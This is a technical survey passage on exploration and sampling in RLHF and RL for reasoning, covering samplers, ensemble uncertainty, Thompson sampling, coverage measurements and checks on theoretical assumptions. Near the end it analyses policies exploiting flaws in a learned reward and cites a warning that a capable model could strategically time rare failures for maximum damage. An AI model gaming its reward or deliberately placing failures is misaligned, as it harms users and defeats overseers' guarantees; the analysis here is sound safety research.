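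Their algorithm, VGB, corrects such errors by sometimes deleting the last token. At each step, it stays at the current prefix with probability 1/2, for technical reasons. Otherwise, it adds a token with probability proportional to π_ref(token | prefix) · V̂(longer prefix), or deletes the last token with probability proportional to V̂(current prefix), where V̂ is the learned value.

This is a random walk on a tree in which the link between a prefix and its parent has weight π_ref(prefix) · V̂(prefix). In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, so if V̂ equals exp(r/β) at finished responses, the walk visits them in exactly the proportions of π\*, whatever errors V̂ has at shorter prefixes. Those errors affect only the walk's speed, provided that V̂ stays within a constant factor of V everywhere.

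VGB takes about H³ steps to produce a response of length H, or 8 million steps for 200 tokens. A modified version takes about H² steps, or 40,000. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and M is ideal, rejecting whole responses at β = 0.1 takes at most about 4.4 million tokens (22,026 responses of 200 tokens each), so the H³ version offers no advantage in that setting. Backtracking becomes more attractive when β is smaller, or when each step is a sentence, since a response of 20 sentences needs only about 8,000 steps.

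In an experiment where a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases, the error in the distribution of output lengths was 92 with token-level sampling and 70 with VGB. The variety of outputs was almost the same. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits in their experiments came with extra computation.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the accuracy of the values by the Bellman error ε. The value of a prefix and the average value of its one-step extensions must be within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. They prove that any sampler needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case to get reasonably close to the target distribution over T steps.

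This is compatible with the result for VGB. VGB assumes that the total error at each prefix is bounded, while a Bellman error can recur at every step and compound to a factor of (1 + ε)^T. If ε is 1/T, that factor stays below e, and polynomial time becomes possible.

One method that achieves it is Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering. It extends N partial responses, called particles, in parallel. After each step it copies those whose value has risen and drops those whose value has fallen. The table compares the lower bound with the number of particles that Zhu and Lu prove sufficient. The table is for the case where one step changes the value by at most a factor of 2 and the output distribution may differ from the target by 0.1 in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

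| Bellman error ε | Lower bound on time, 200 steps, ignoring constants | Sufficient particles, 200 steps | Sufficient particles, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 330,000 | 1.7 × 10^54 | 335 million |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 9 billion | 20,000 |
| 0.005 | 1.9 | 25 million | 11,000 |

The bounds are too far apart to show how much computation is needed, but both are lower when the values are more accurate and there are fewer steps. With a single particle, a sampler that weights each next step by its value has a total variation error of at most 2Tε. At 200 steps, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0025. Zhu and Lu also analyse a correction that generates complete responses in sequence and accepts or rejects each to remove the bias. The computation it needs grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy.

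None of these bounds for approximate values counts the labels needed to learn the values. Ordinary regression controls the mean squared error, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient sampler can have a useful guarantee based only on a bound on the mean squared error of the estimated log-values. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier theory assumes a reward model of given accuracy without examining whether finite preference data can produce one. The guarantee for SpannerSampling does count labels, but it covers only linear rewards.

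Accurate sampling may also be the wrong goal for some tasks. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen et al., 2026) derives conditions under which particle filtering samples accurately and proves a limit that applies to all such methods. In the paper's experiments, the conditions predicted how closely the samples matched the target distribution but did not always predict how many final answers were correct.

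## Using estimated uncertainty to choose what to ask about

During training, a system needs a pair of responses whose comparison will be informative, rather than an accurate sample from the optimal policy. A common shortcut is to draw a small pool of responses from the current model, estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each pair, and ask the annotator about the most uncertain pair. A pool of 16 responses has only 120 pairs, so scoring them all is easy. This search finds the pair with the highest estimated uncertainty in the pool, but it ignores every response outside it.

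### What a pool can contain

The table applies this to the rare-response example. It assumes that the model does not change, each prompt gets one label, and the uncertainty estimate picks out the good response whenever the pool contains it.

| Responses in the pool | Chance that it contains the good response | Average labels until the first one on the good response | Average responses drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
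| 2 | 0.2% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 63 | 1,007 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 1,582 |
| 6,400 | 99.8% | 1 | 6,411 |

Increasing the number of responses from 2 to 16 cuts the number of labels by a factor of eight but barely changes the amount of sampling. Even a pool of 6,400 has only a 0.6% chance of containing a response whose probability is one in a million.

Changing the selection rule cannot remove this limit. A pool of 16 comes from only 16 draws, so no rule can select a response with more than 16 times the probability that the model gives it. In Zhu and Mineiro's terms, the selection is an h-smoothed policy with h = 1/16 and the current model as its base distribution. Training can shift the limit by changing the current model. If an update raises the good response's probability from 0.1% to 1%, the next pool has a 15% chance of containing it.

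The 62 labels before the first useful one are all for pairs of dull responses. SpannerSampling would discard those pairs without labelling them. A pool-based system could do the same by setting a minimum uncertainty for requesting a label, but none of the systems below has one.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

LinUCB computes uncertainty from a matrix of past features. Neural reward models have no such formula, so engineers often train an ensemble of several reward models on the same labels and measure how much their predictions differ.

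Asghari and colleagues build 100 members on top of one shared network. Each member's reward is the sum of a common estimate, the output of a small fixed random network, and the output of a small trained network. The trained network can learn to cancel the random one on responses like those in the data, so the members come to agree there. Their rewards still differ on unfamiliar responses, where training has not cancelled the differences between their random networks. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

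For each pair in the pool, each of the 100 members predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the system queries the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Measuring disagreement about the winner instead of the rewards avoids pairs with a predictable outcome. If half the members estimate a reward difference of 5 and half estimate 7, they predict win probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9%. If half estimate −1 and half estimate 1, the predictions are 27% and 73%. The estimates of the reward difference are 2 apart in both cases, but the spread in win probabilities is 80 times larger in the second.

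In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The response pair with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the largest is "positive" and "Neutral."

Unlike LinUCB's width for linear rewards, the spread of a neural ensemble is not proven to cover the true reward. All 100 members also use the same features from the shared network, so they cannot disagree about how two responses compare if that network gives both the same features.

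### Separating online updating from uncertainty

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had not yet been through RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension, with one label per prompt.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair that gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The initial model | Random |
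| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained from the start every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | The current model, updated every 64 labels | Random pair from a pool of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated every 64 labels | Pair with the largest variance in a pool of 16 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the value of uncertainty fairly well. The reward models differ slightly because the ensemble version uses larger final layers, but these layers did not help the other algorithms. The win-rate curves show a gain from online updating and a further gain from choosing uncertain pairs. With both, fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

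The algorithm needs fewer labels but more computation. For each labelled prompt, it generates 16 responses. It also generates 16 for another prompt that gets no label, and trains on the reward model's scores for those 16. That makes 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels, compared with two per label in Online DPO.

The paper proves no regret bound, and none of the earlier theorems covers its combination of training steps. When drawing the pool, the model chooses each token from its five most likely options, so a good response that needs a less likely token at any position cannot enter the pool, even if the model gives it a positive probability. The KL penalty pulls the model towards a moving average of its own recent parameters, not towards the base model, so the algorithm's target is not the KL-regularised optimum π\* that most of the theorems use as their benchmark. Earlier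 online algorithms tended to collapse after some number of batches. To prevent this, the algorithm adds a small positive constant to every training signal, which would otherwise be the predicted win probability minus 1/2.

The simulator that replaced the annotators follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and it also judged the final win rates. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how quickly an algorithm can learn one consistent, fairly complex set of preferences. It could not show whether a model had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and it leaves out disagreements between real annotators.

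Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. They fit each algorithm's win rates with a curve of the form 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels, and extrapolate. For the offline curve, this means going from 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply that the exponent b is about 2.2 times as large for the online algorithm as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold. The projection justifies running the larger experiment to test it.

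### Thompson sampling within a pool

An earlier system, SEA, used pools and ensembles to approximate Thompson sampling. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first give the exact algorithm, which they call "intractable". It chooses the first response in each pair by Thompson sampling, drawing a reward function from the posterior and taking the best response under it. How it chooses the second depends on who gives the feedback. If the feedback comes from users of a live product, both responses should be good, so the algorithm repeats the same step with a newly drawn reward function. If it comes from paid annotators, a poor response does no harm, so the algorithm picks the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome.

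SEA replaces the posterior with 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the set of all responses with 20 draws from the current model. To draw a reward function, it picks one of the 20 networks at random. Liu and colleagues considered the kind of optimisation oracle that SpannerIGW uses, but judged its assumption of linear scores impractical for language models.

The method also includes a step meant to improve the pool itself. After the first 1,000 labels, a random member of the ensemble, instead of the annotator, labels about 30% of the training pairs. This trains the model to write responses that individual members score highly, so that the best of 20 draws comes closer to each member's true maximum, although no theorem bounds the remaining gap.

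The experiments trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. SEA reached the same win rates as passive online DPO with a fifth to a half of the labels. Choosing pairs by uncertainty improved results, and training on the ensemble's labels improved them further. The experiments also tested XPO with updates every 128 labels, which is closer to the setting of its theorem than the three large batches that Xie and colleagues used. XPO did slightly better than passive online DPO on the smallest model but not on the larger ones. When GPT-4o mini replaced the reward model as annotator, XPO finished ahead of passive online DPO but behind SEA.

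Liu and colleagues also found that selecting the two most uncertain responses, much as Asghari and colleagues later did, produced the worst responses during training but a good final model. Pairing a Thompson sample with an uncertain opponent produced a better final model. Part of the difference may be because Liu and colleagues chose the purely uncertain pairs using the variance of the reward difference, which can favour pairs with a predictable winner.

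One variant kept the language model fixed, trained only the ensemble, and answered with the best of several sampled responses. It stopped improving once the ensemble had converged, because the ensemble could only choose among responses that the fixed model produced.

### Training the model to be the Thompson sampler

Thompson sampling chooses each response with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. A language model that generated responses with these probabilities would carry out Thompson sampling without a pool of candidate responses or a search for a maximum. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) presents ToSFiT, a method that trains a model towards these probabilities.

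ToSFiT looks for the best response to a single prompt and learns from numerical scores. Its reward model is a Gaussian process, which here means Bayesian linear regression on fixed features. It gives the reward of each response y a posterior mean μ(y) and standard deviation σ(y) without any gradient training. The language model π then trains to maximise

V(π) = average of [μ(y) + σ(y) · √(2 log(1/π(y)))] over responses drawn from π.

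The policy with the highest V, written π̃, approximates Thompson sampling. The square root is 1.2 for a response with probability 0.5 and 3.7 for one with probability 0.001, so the bonus for uncertainty is larger when the response is rare. Computing π̃ exactly would again require summing over all responses to make the probabilities add up to one. ToSFiT instead draws 16 responses per round, takes one gradient step on V, and requests a score for one of the responses.

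### A regret bound that includes the lag

Menet and colleagues bound the expected regret against the single best response, with no KL penalty, by

√(C · H · T · γ_T) + the expected sum over rounds of [V(π̃_t) − V(π_t)].

C is a constant that depends on the noise in the scores. H is the average entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its responses are and is at most the logarithm of the number of possible responses. γ_T is the most information that T scores can give about the rewards, and it is of order d log T for linear rewards with d features. The theorem assumes that the true rewards are drawn from the Gaussian prior.

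For the exact policy π̃, the sum is zero, and the bound improves on an earlier one of order √(NT), where N is the number of responses. With 10 features, prior and noise standard deviations of 1, and the largest possible entropy for 10^1000 responses (2,303), the square-root term falls to 0.1 per round after about 110 million scores. If the model's entropy is 50, the term reaches 0.1 after about 1.7 million scores.

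The sum measures how far the trained policy lags behind the exact one, so it includes the loss caused by leaving out the search. Suppose a prompt has a common response whose reward is known to be 0 and a rare one whose reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact policy writes the rare response 61% of the time and has V = 0.607. A base model that writes it 0.1% of the time has V = 0.004. The lag is about 0.60 per round, which is more than the 0.40 per round that the base model actually loses on average, so the bound is not useful until training moves the policy.

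Training may not change the model for some time. If all 16 draws are the dull response, they have equal scores and the gradient estimate is zero. That happens in 98.4% of rounds, so the first informative update takes about 63 rounds on average. The bound remains valid during those rounds because the lag term accounts for the loss. A developer cannot measure this term for a real model either, because V(π̃) depends on every response.

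Menet and colleagues recognise that the lag could dominate their bound. They conclude that training should start from a model that already generates plausible responses, and should proceed in small steps so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. Their experiments support both points. In a quantum-circuit task, leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the results much worse. With a large learning rate, progress was fast at first and then stalled.

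ToSFiT found better responses than seven alternatives in three tasks: writing a help-page answer that matches a hidden reference, designing stable proteins, and designing quantum circuits with low energy. One alternative, ordinary Thompson sampling over a fixed pool of 1,000 responses, found good responses faster than undirected sampling but could not choose any response outside the pool. Another trained the model on μ alone, without the uncertainty term, and also did worse than ToSFiT.

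These tasks are quite different from RLHF. Each has a single prompt, and a program computes the scores without noise. The experiments tracked the best score so far, not the average loss that the theorem bounds. Applying the method to many prompts and to human comparisons would need a different reward model, and the features would probably have to change during training.

### Counting final answers

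In some tasks, the list becomes short again if it contains only final answers instead of whole responses. Two mathematical derivations may share hardly any sentences but end in the same number. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that even a large number of samples produced fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average. A program can count each of these answers exactly, whereas COPO had to estimate its counts of whole responses.

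Their starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that draws a group of responses to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. They add a bonus of

min(1, 1/√N(x,a)),

multiplied by a constant, where N(x,a) is the number of times answer a has appeared for question x.

The plain bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its performance on new ones. A likely reason is that a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. A bandit algorithm retries an uncertain option because its feedback is noisy, but repeating a wrong answer gives no new information about that question. Song and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the signal for an answer is positive until the answer has appeared four times and negative after that. Another version ignores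 past appearances and penalises answers that repeat within the current group.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion solved at the end of training on the harder of the two main datasets.

| Method | Llama, one attempt | Llama, 32 attempts | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
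| With count bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| With count bonus minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| With penalty for repeats | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

The gains are clearest for Llama. For Qwen with 32 attempts they are about as large as the variation between random seeds.

The paper also reports a drawback of passive exploration that the two-response example could not show. Standard GRPO at first solved training questions faster than the base model, but over the whole run it solved fewer than the base model would have with the same number of samples. As the model concentrated on the right answers to questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied. So generalisation across prompts, which may help a model find rare good responses, can also make those responses less likely.

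### When a small set of answers helps in theory

Song and colleagues study a bandit problem with K reasoning traces and only m answers, where the reward depends on the answer alone. They prove that a regret bound in terms of m instead of K is impossible without a further assumption. If s of the K traces lead to the best answer, and the learner can't tell where a trace leads until it tries it, the regret is at least of order min(T, K/s), multiplied by the reward gap. When one trace in 1,000 leads to the best answer, the learner must expect to try on the order of 1,000 traces, even if there are few possible answers.

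The strong generalisation assumption removes K. Under it, a learner that has seen one trace with a given answer can recognise and avoid every other trace with that answer. Each new attempt then produces a new answer, so m attempts find them all, and a standard bandit algorithm over the m answers has regret of order √(mT log T). With 50 answers and a checker that makes no mistakes, 50 attempts would be enough to identify the correct answer.

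A milder version lets the learner avoid only a fraction of the traces that lead to an answer it has seen. If that fraction is 90% and one trace in 1,000 is right, the theorem gives a search of about 100 attempts. The true search takes somewhat longer, because the proof assumes the exclusions apply from the start, while the learner can exclude an answer's traces only after that answer has appeared. The theorem still correctly shows that generalisation shortens the search for a rare good response, but that rarity continues to lengthen the search unless generalisation is perfect.

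These assumptions concern the learner, not the task, and no one has shown that a language model trained with GRPO satisfies them. The approach also needs a task where a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so it doesn't work for essays or advice, which have no final answer to count.

### Measuring novelty in hidden states

For tasks without a short list of answers, the model's internal features can replace the count. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) averages the last layer's activations over all tokens in a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The method measures novelty by the square of LinUCB's width, computed from the responses selected so far. It draws a pool of responses, usually 6,400, and repeatedly selects the one with the largest width. This is the same greedy search that finds an optimal design,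 restricted to the pool.

A checking program then tests the selected responses until it finds a correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method improved efficiency, measured by the number of checks, by more than 50% over random selection on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The improvement was largest on hard questions. In a protein design test that used two computed scores in place of laboratory work, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7.

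Novel responses are not always good, however. The method either did not help or did harm with the weakest models, whose features may be less informative. It also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being correct. A theorem about linear rewards still holds when such responses are labeled, because each label rules out a direction in a space of fixed dimension. But a system limited to a few dozen checks may use them all on incoherent responses.

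This method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, since the system still writes thousands of responses. A variant removes the need for a pool of responses by adding the novelty bonus to the model's token probabilities as it writes. On 200 hard mathematics questions, this variant solved fewer than ordinary sampling until the number of responses passed roughly 500 to 640, and more after that. It also needs at least one extra pass through the network for every token.

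Tuyls and colleagues prove no theorems. They describe their selection method as a simplified, practical adaptation of SpannerSampling. The features are fixed during selection, as SpannerSampling's guarantee requires. But nobody has shown that correctness is linear in those features, and the pool size does not depend on how rare good responses are.

The same measure can serve as a bonus in training, where each response's novelty relative to the others in its group is added to its GRPO reward. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the model trained with plain GRPO did in 256. That comparison used only 30 problems, which also served as the validation set. On AIME and two larger sets of problems, the bonus also prevented the loss of variety that plain GRPO causes, so with many attempts the trained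 model did at least about as well as the base model.

The training version gives no bonus to a group in which every response is wrong, because giving one made results worse. If a group has eight responses and the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups for that question get no exploration bonus. The bonus helps the model keep several ways of solving problems it can already solve sometimes. The model still has to find its first correct answer to a hard question by chance, or through what it learns on easier ones.

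## Checking the assumptions in a real training run

A developer can estimate how often a model finds a correct answer by chance, and can test most of the other conditions that guarantees rely on. The first step, which needs no experiment, is to calculate the bound using the run's β, number of labels and number of features. If the result exceeds the largest loss any policy could have, the theorem gives no information about the run. At β = 0.1, for example, the greedy-sampling bound exceeds that maximum until about 10^13 rounds. If the bound is below the maximum, the next step is to test its assumptions.

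| Assumption | Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is worth matching | Estimate how often the benchmark policy itself would succeed on the prompts that matter | The benchmark policy would also fail on them |
| Coverage: the base model sometimes writes good responses | Draw many responses to each training prompt and count the good ones | No successes, or successes only on easy prompts |
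| Realizability of the reward | Collect fresh labels on the current model's responses during training | The learned reward rises while the fresh labels get worse |
| Realizability of the policy | Repeat the fit with a larger model | The larger model fits held-out comparisons clearly better |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Compare predicted win probabilities with new labels on the pairs the system selects | Responses with a predicted 90% chance win far less often |
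| Training minimised the loss | Compute the same loss for models from other runs | Another model has a lower loss |

These measurements can expose a false assumption, but they cannot prove that one holds for every possible response.

### A theorem that excludes free text

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound that looks close to practice because it covers ordinary gradient training. With n prompts and T steps of stochastic gradient ascent, the shortfall from the KL-regularised optimum is of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes 100 prompts, but reducing the first to 0.1 takes 100 million steps.

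The assumptions rule out most real systems. The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and that the algorithm has access to the true rewards, so the bound does not account for errors in a learned reward. When the prompts do not cover every feature direction, which is the realistic case, the analysis also assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors, so with 4,096 features a prompt can have at most 4,096 possible responses, far fewer than 10^1000.

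One part of Li and colleagues' analysis is still a useful model for the last row of the checklist. They separate the loss caused by incomplete training from the losses caused by a limited set of prompts, and use the size of the gradient to bound the loss from incomplete training. This works because, under their assumptions, every point where the gradient is zero has the same value, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

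### Measuring coverage by repeated sampling

One can measure coverage by drawing many responses to one prompt from the base model and checking each. If the success rate is p, all n draws fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. If 1,000 draws all fail, one can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. It could be one in 400 or one in 10^50. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan a search. Finding an approach of probability p, with a chance η of missing it, takes about log(1/η)/p draws. For a one-in-a-million approach and η = 5%, that is about three million draws.

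If sampling finds no successes, even the benchmark can remain unknown. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the KL-regularised optimum succeeds 98.5% of the time if the base rate is 0.3%, but only 2.2% of the time if the base rate is one in a million. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the coverage coefficient, and sampling can provide one only if it finds successes. Ten successes in 1,000 draws put the base rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, while one success in 1,000 puts it between 0.003% and 0.56%.

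The draws should use the training prompts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models to apply two operations in sequence to strings of digits. One version of Gemma-3-1B solved none of 150 held-out problems in 64 draws each, yet reinforcement learning (RL) raised its success rate on them to 48%. Qu then found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 draws. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 per draw, and at that rate 9,600 held-out draws would contain no success about 64% of the time. Two other models with no held-out successes did not improve.

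One success is rarely enough for training. In GRPO, a group of responses that all fail gives no learning signal, because every reward equals the group's average. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on puzzles where the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They predicted which runs would learn to switch from the expected number of groups containing a successful switch:

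number of groups × [1 − (1 − p)^N],

where N is the number of attempts in a group. About 35 such groups gave even odds, 10 gave a one-in-ten chance and 80 gave nine in ten. If p = 0.001 and N = 8, reaching 35 takes about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 responses. The threshold changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so 35 is not a constant that developers can apply to large language models. Because the sampler is itself the model in training, its coverage can change as it learns: when the correct switch was too rare, RL removed a quarter to a half of its remaining probability.

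### Can training go beyond what the base model samples?

Poor coverage at the start would matter less if RL regularly found solutions that the base model almost never writes. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether RL does this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used mathematics, programming and visual problems, and mostly Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, for k up to 1,024.

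The RL models scored higher at small k, but the base models scored higher as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL counterpart at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

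Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers. Among the hardest AIME problems the model solved, five of the six clear cases included at least one valid derivation.

The 2025 paper *ProRL* instead argues that prolonged RL can train a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions lost a verified success after RL than gained one. Four papers from 2026 also found little or no expansion from standard RL: *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement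 Learning?* (2026), *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Models | Draws per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | The base model could already solve all 29 school mathematics problems that RL had fixed |
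| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 512 | On 120 AIME problems, the 4B RL model led by 19.8% to 10.3% at k = 1 but trailed by 61.4% to 61.6% at k = 256; the 8B model trailed by 66.8% to 68.3% |
| Yang | 20 released RL models, 1.5B to 32B | 8 | Solving problems that the base model failed every time added at most 2.1 points to the average score |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models of 7B to 8B | 256 | Plain RL changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average |

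Eight draws are too few to show that a base model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it 10% of the time fails all eight 43% of the time. Yang allowed for this by subtracting the cases where only the base model succeeded, and then rechecked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved. The result held for only 3.5% of them. Yang also tested ProRL v2. At the token limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit.

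The RL model may have learned something useful for hard problems even though it tied with the base model at k = 256. Zhang and colleagues generated most of each response with the 4B base model but used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, significantly more than the RL model. They caution that a finite number of samples cannot reveal everything a model can generate.

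Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions from a teacher, and then ran RL. This result supports adding outside examples where coverage is poor, but it doesn't support relying on RL alone to discover the solutions.

The best evidence for the other side comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues. They taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then used RL with a token limit too short for step-by-step solutions to the harder circuits. At four difficulty levels with 40 circuits each, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. Every success used at least one valid shortcut that merged several steps, and the model also applied a shortcut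 that training had never required.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL can strengthen simple steps the model already performs sometimes, and that these combine into solutions that were previously out of reach. If a solution needs 20 steps and each succeeds half the time, the full solution succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each step's success rate to 90% raises the full solution's to about 12%.

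The starting coverage of whole responses can therefore underestimate what training can achieve when easier problems teach the necessary steps. But the comparisons of released models suggest that ordinary training seldom gains much in this way, and no theorem discussed so far establishes when it will. It is safer to budget for the measured coverage and repeat the same sampling after training to see whether coverage has improved. All of these experiments used answers that a program can check, so they don't show what happens with human preferences.

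### When the learned reward is wrong

When realizability fails, the learned reward has errors no matter how much data is used to fit it, and training shifts probability towards responses whose learned reward is too high. Suppose that 0.1% of the base model's responses exploit a flaw in the learned reward and have a learned reward of 1 but a true quality of 0. Another 10% are good, with a learned reward and true quality of 0.8, and the rest have 0.5 for both. The table shows the exact KL-regularised optimum for the learned reward.

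| β | Share of responses exploiting the flaw | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.004 |

True quality rises at first and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps rising. Every trained policy in the table is exactly optimal for the learned reward, so its regret under that reward is zero. A bound on regret under the learned reward therefore cannot show the collapse.

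Testing the reward model before training may miss the problem too. A sample of 1,000 base-model responses has a 37% chance of containing none that exploit the flaw. The reward's mean squared error is only 0.001 on base-model responses, but 0.35 on responses from the policy with β = 0.05. Such a collapse can be severe, as in Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where weak regularisation made DPO's win rate fall almost to zero.

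The fresh labels in the checklist should therefore cover the current model's responses and come from judges who did not supply the reward model's training data. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes a reward model's failure to generalise from mistakes in human judgement. New labels can reveal a failure to generalise, but if people cannot spot a subtle error in a long program, a second group may miss it too. UK AISI also warns that when developers fix each exploit they discover, the exploits that are harder to catch are likely to remain.

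### Checking uncertainty and training

Calibration is easier to test. Researchers can group new comparisons by the predicted probability that one response wins, and count how often it does. If a system gives one response a 90% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons, those responses should win about 880 to 920 times, so 750 wins would show serious overconfidence. The test should use the pairs that the system selects for labelling, because selecting pairs with the highest uncertainty estimates also favours pairs where those estimates are wrong.

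Good calibration on these pairs is a weaker condition than LinUCB's, which also covers responses that have not been sampled. An ensemble whose members share features can pass the calibration test and still give wrong predictions with low uncertainty for those responses.

One way to test how well training minimised its loss is to compute that loss for other available models, such as those from different random seeds or one fine-tuned on the best responses found so far. If any of them has a lower loss, the run missed the minimum, which can easily happen with a non-convex loss like XPO's. Several seeds are also worth running because outcomes can vary widely. Of 210 runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues with rare switches, 138 learned to switch on none of nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between, and two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes.

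A developer can also test a theorem's prediction directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that offline DPO and two-stage online RLHF reach equally good policies if the reward and policy classes match, optimisation is exact and some further conditions hold. Its experiments compared offline and online DPO with the same preference data, loss and training settings. GPT-4o chose a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries over human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice. The paper argues that imperfect optimisation affects both methods equally, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. It suggests instead that a good reward function is simpler to learn than a good policy.

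### Rare failures inside the permitted error

Even if every assumption holds and the average loss is at most 0.001, with rewards between 0 and 1, the model could still receive 0 instead of 1 on one prompt in 1,000, which is 1,000 failures in a million requests. The bound does not limit how harmful these failures are, because a useless answer and a disastrous one can both have reward 0. The bound also covers only the distribution of prompts used in training.

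In discussing the safety guarantees it hopes to obtain, UK AISI notes that learning theory usually gives a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as random draws from the data distribution. In the worst case for safety, a capable model could "strategically control the failures", for instance by failing only when a failure would do the most damage. A bound on the average failure rate is the same whether the failures are random or strategic.

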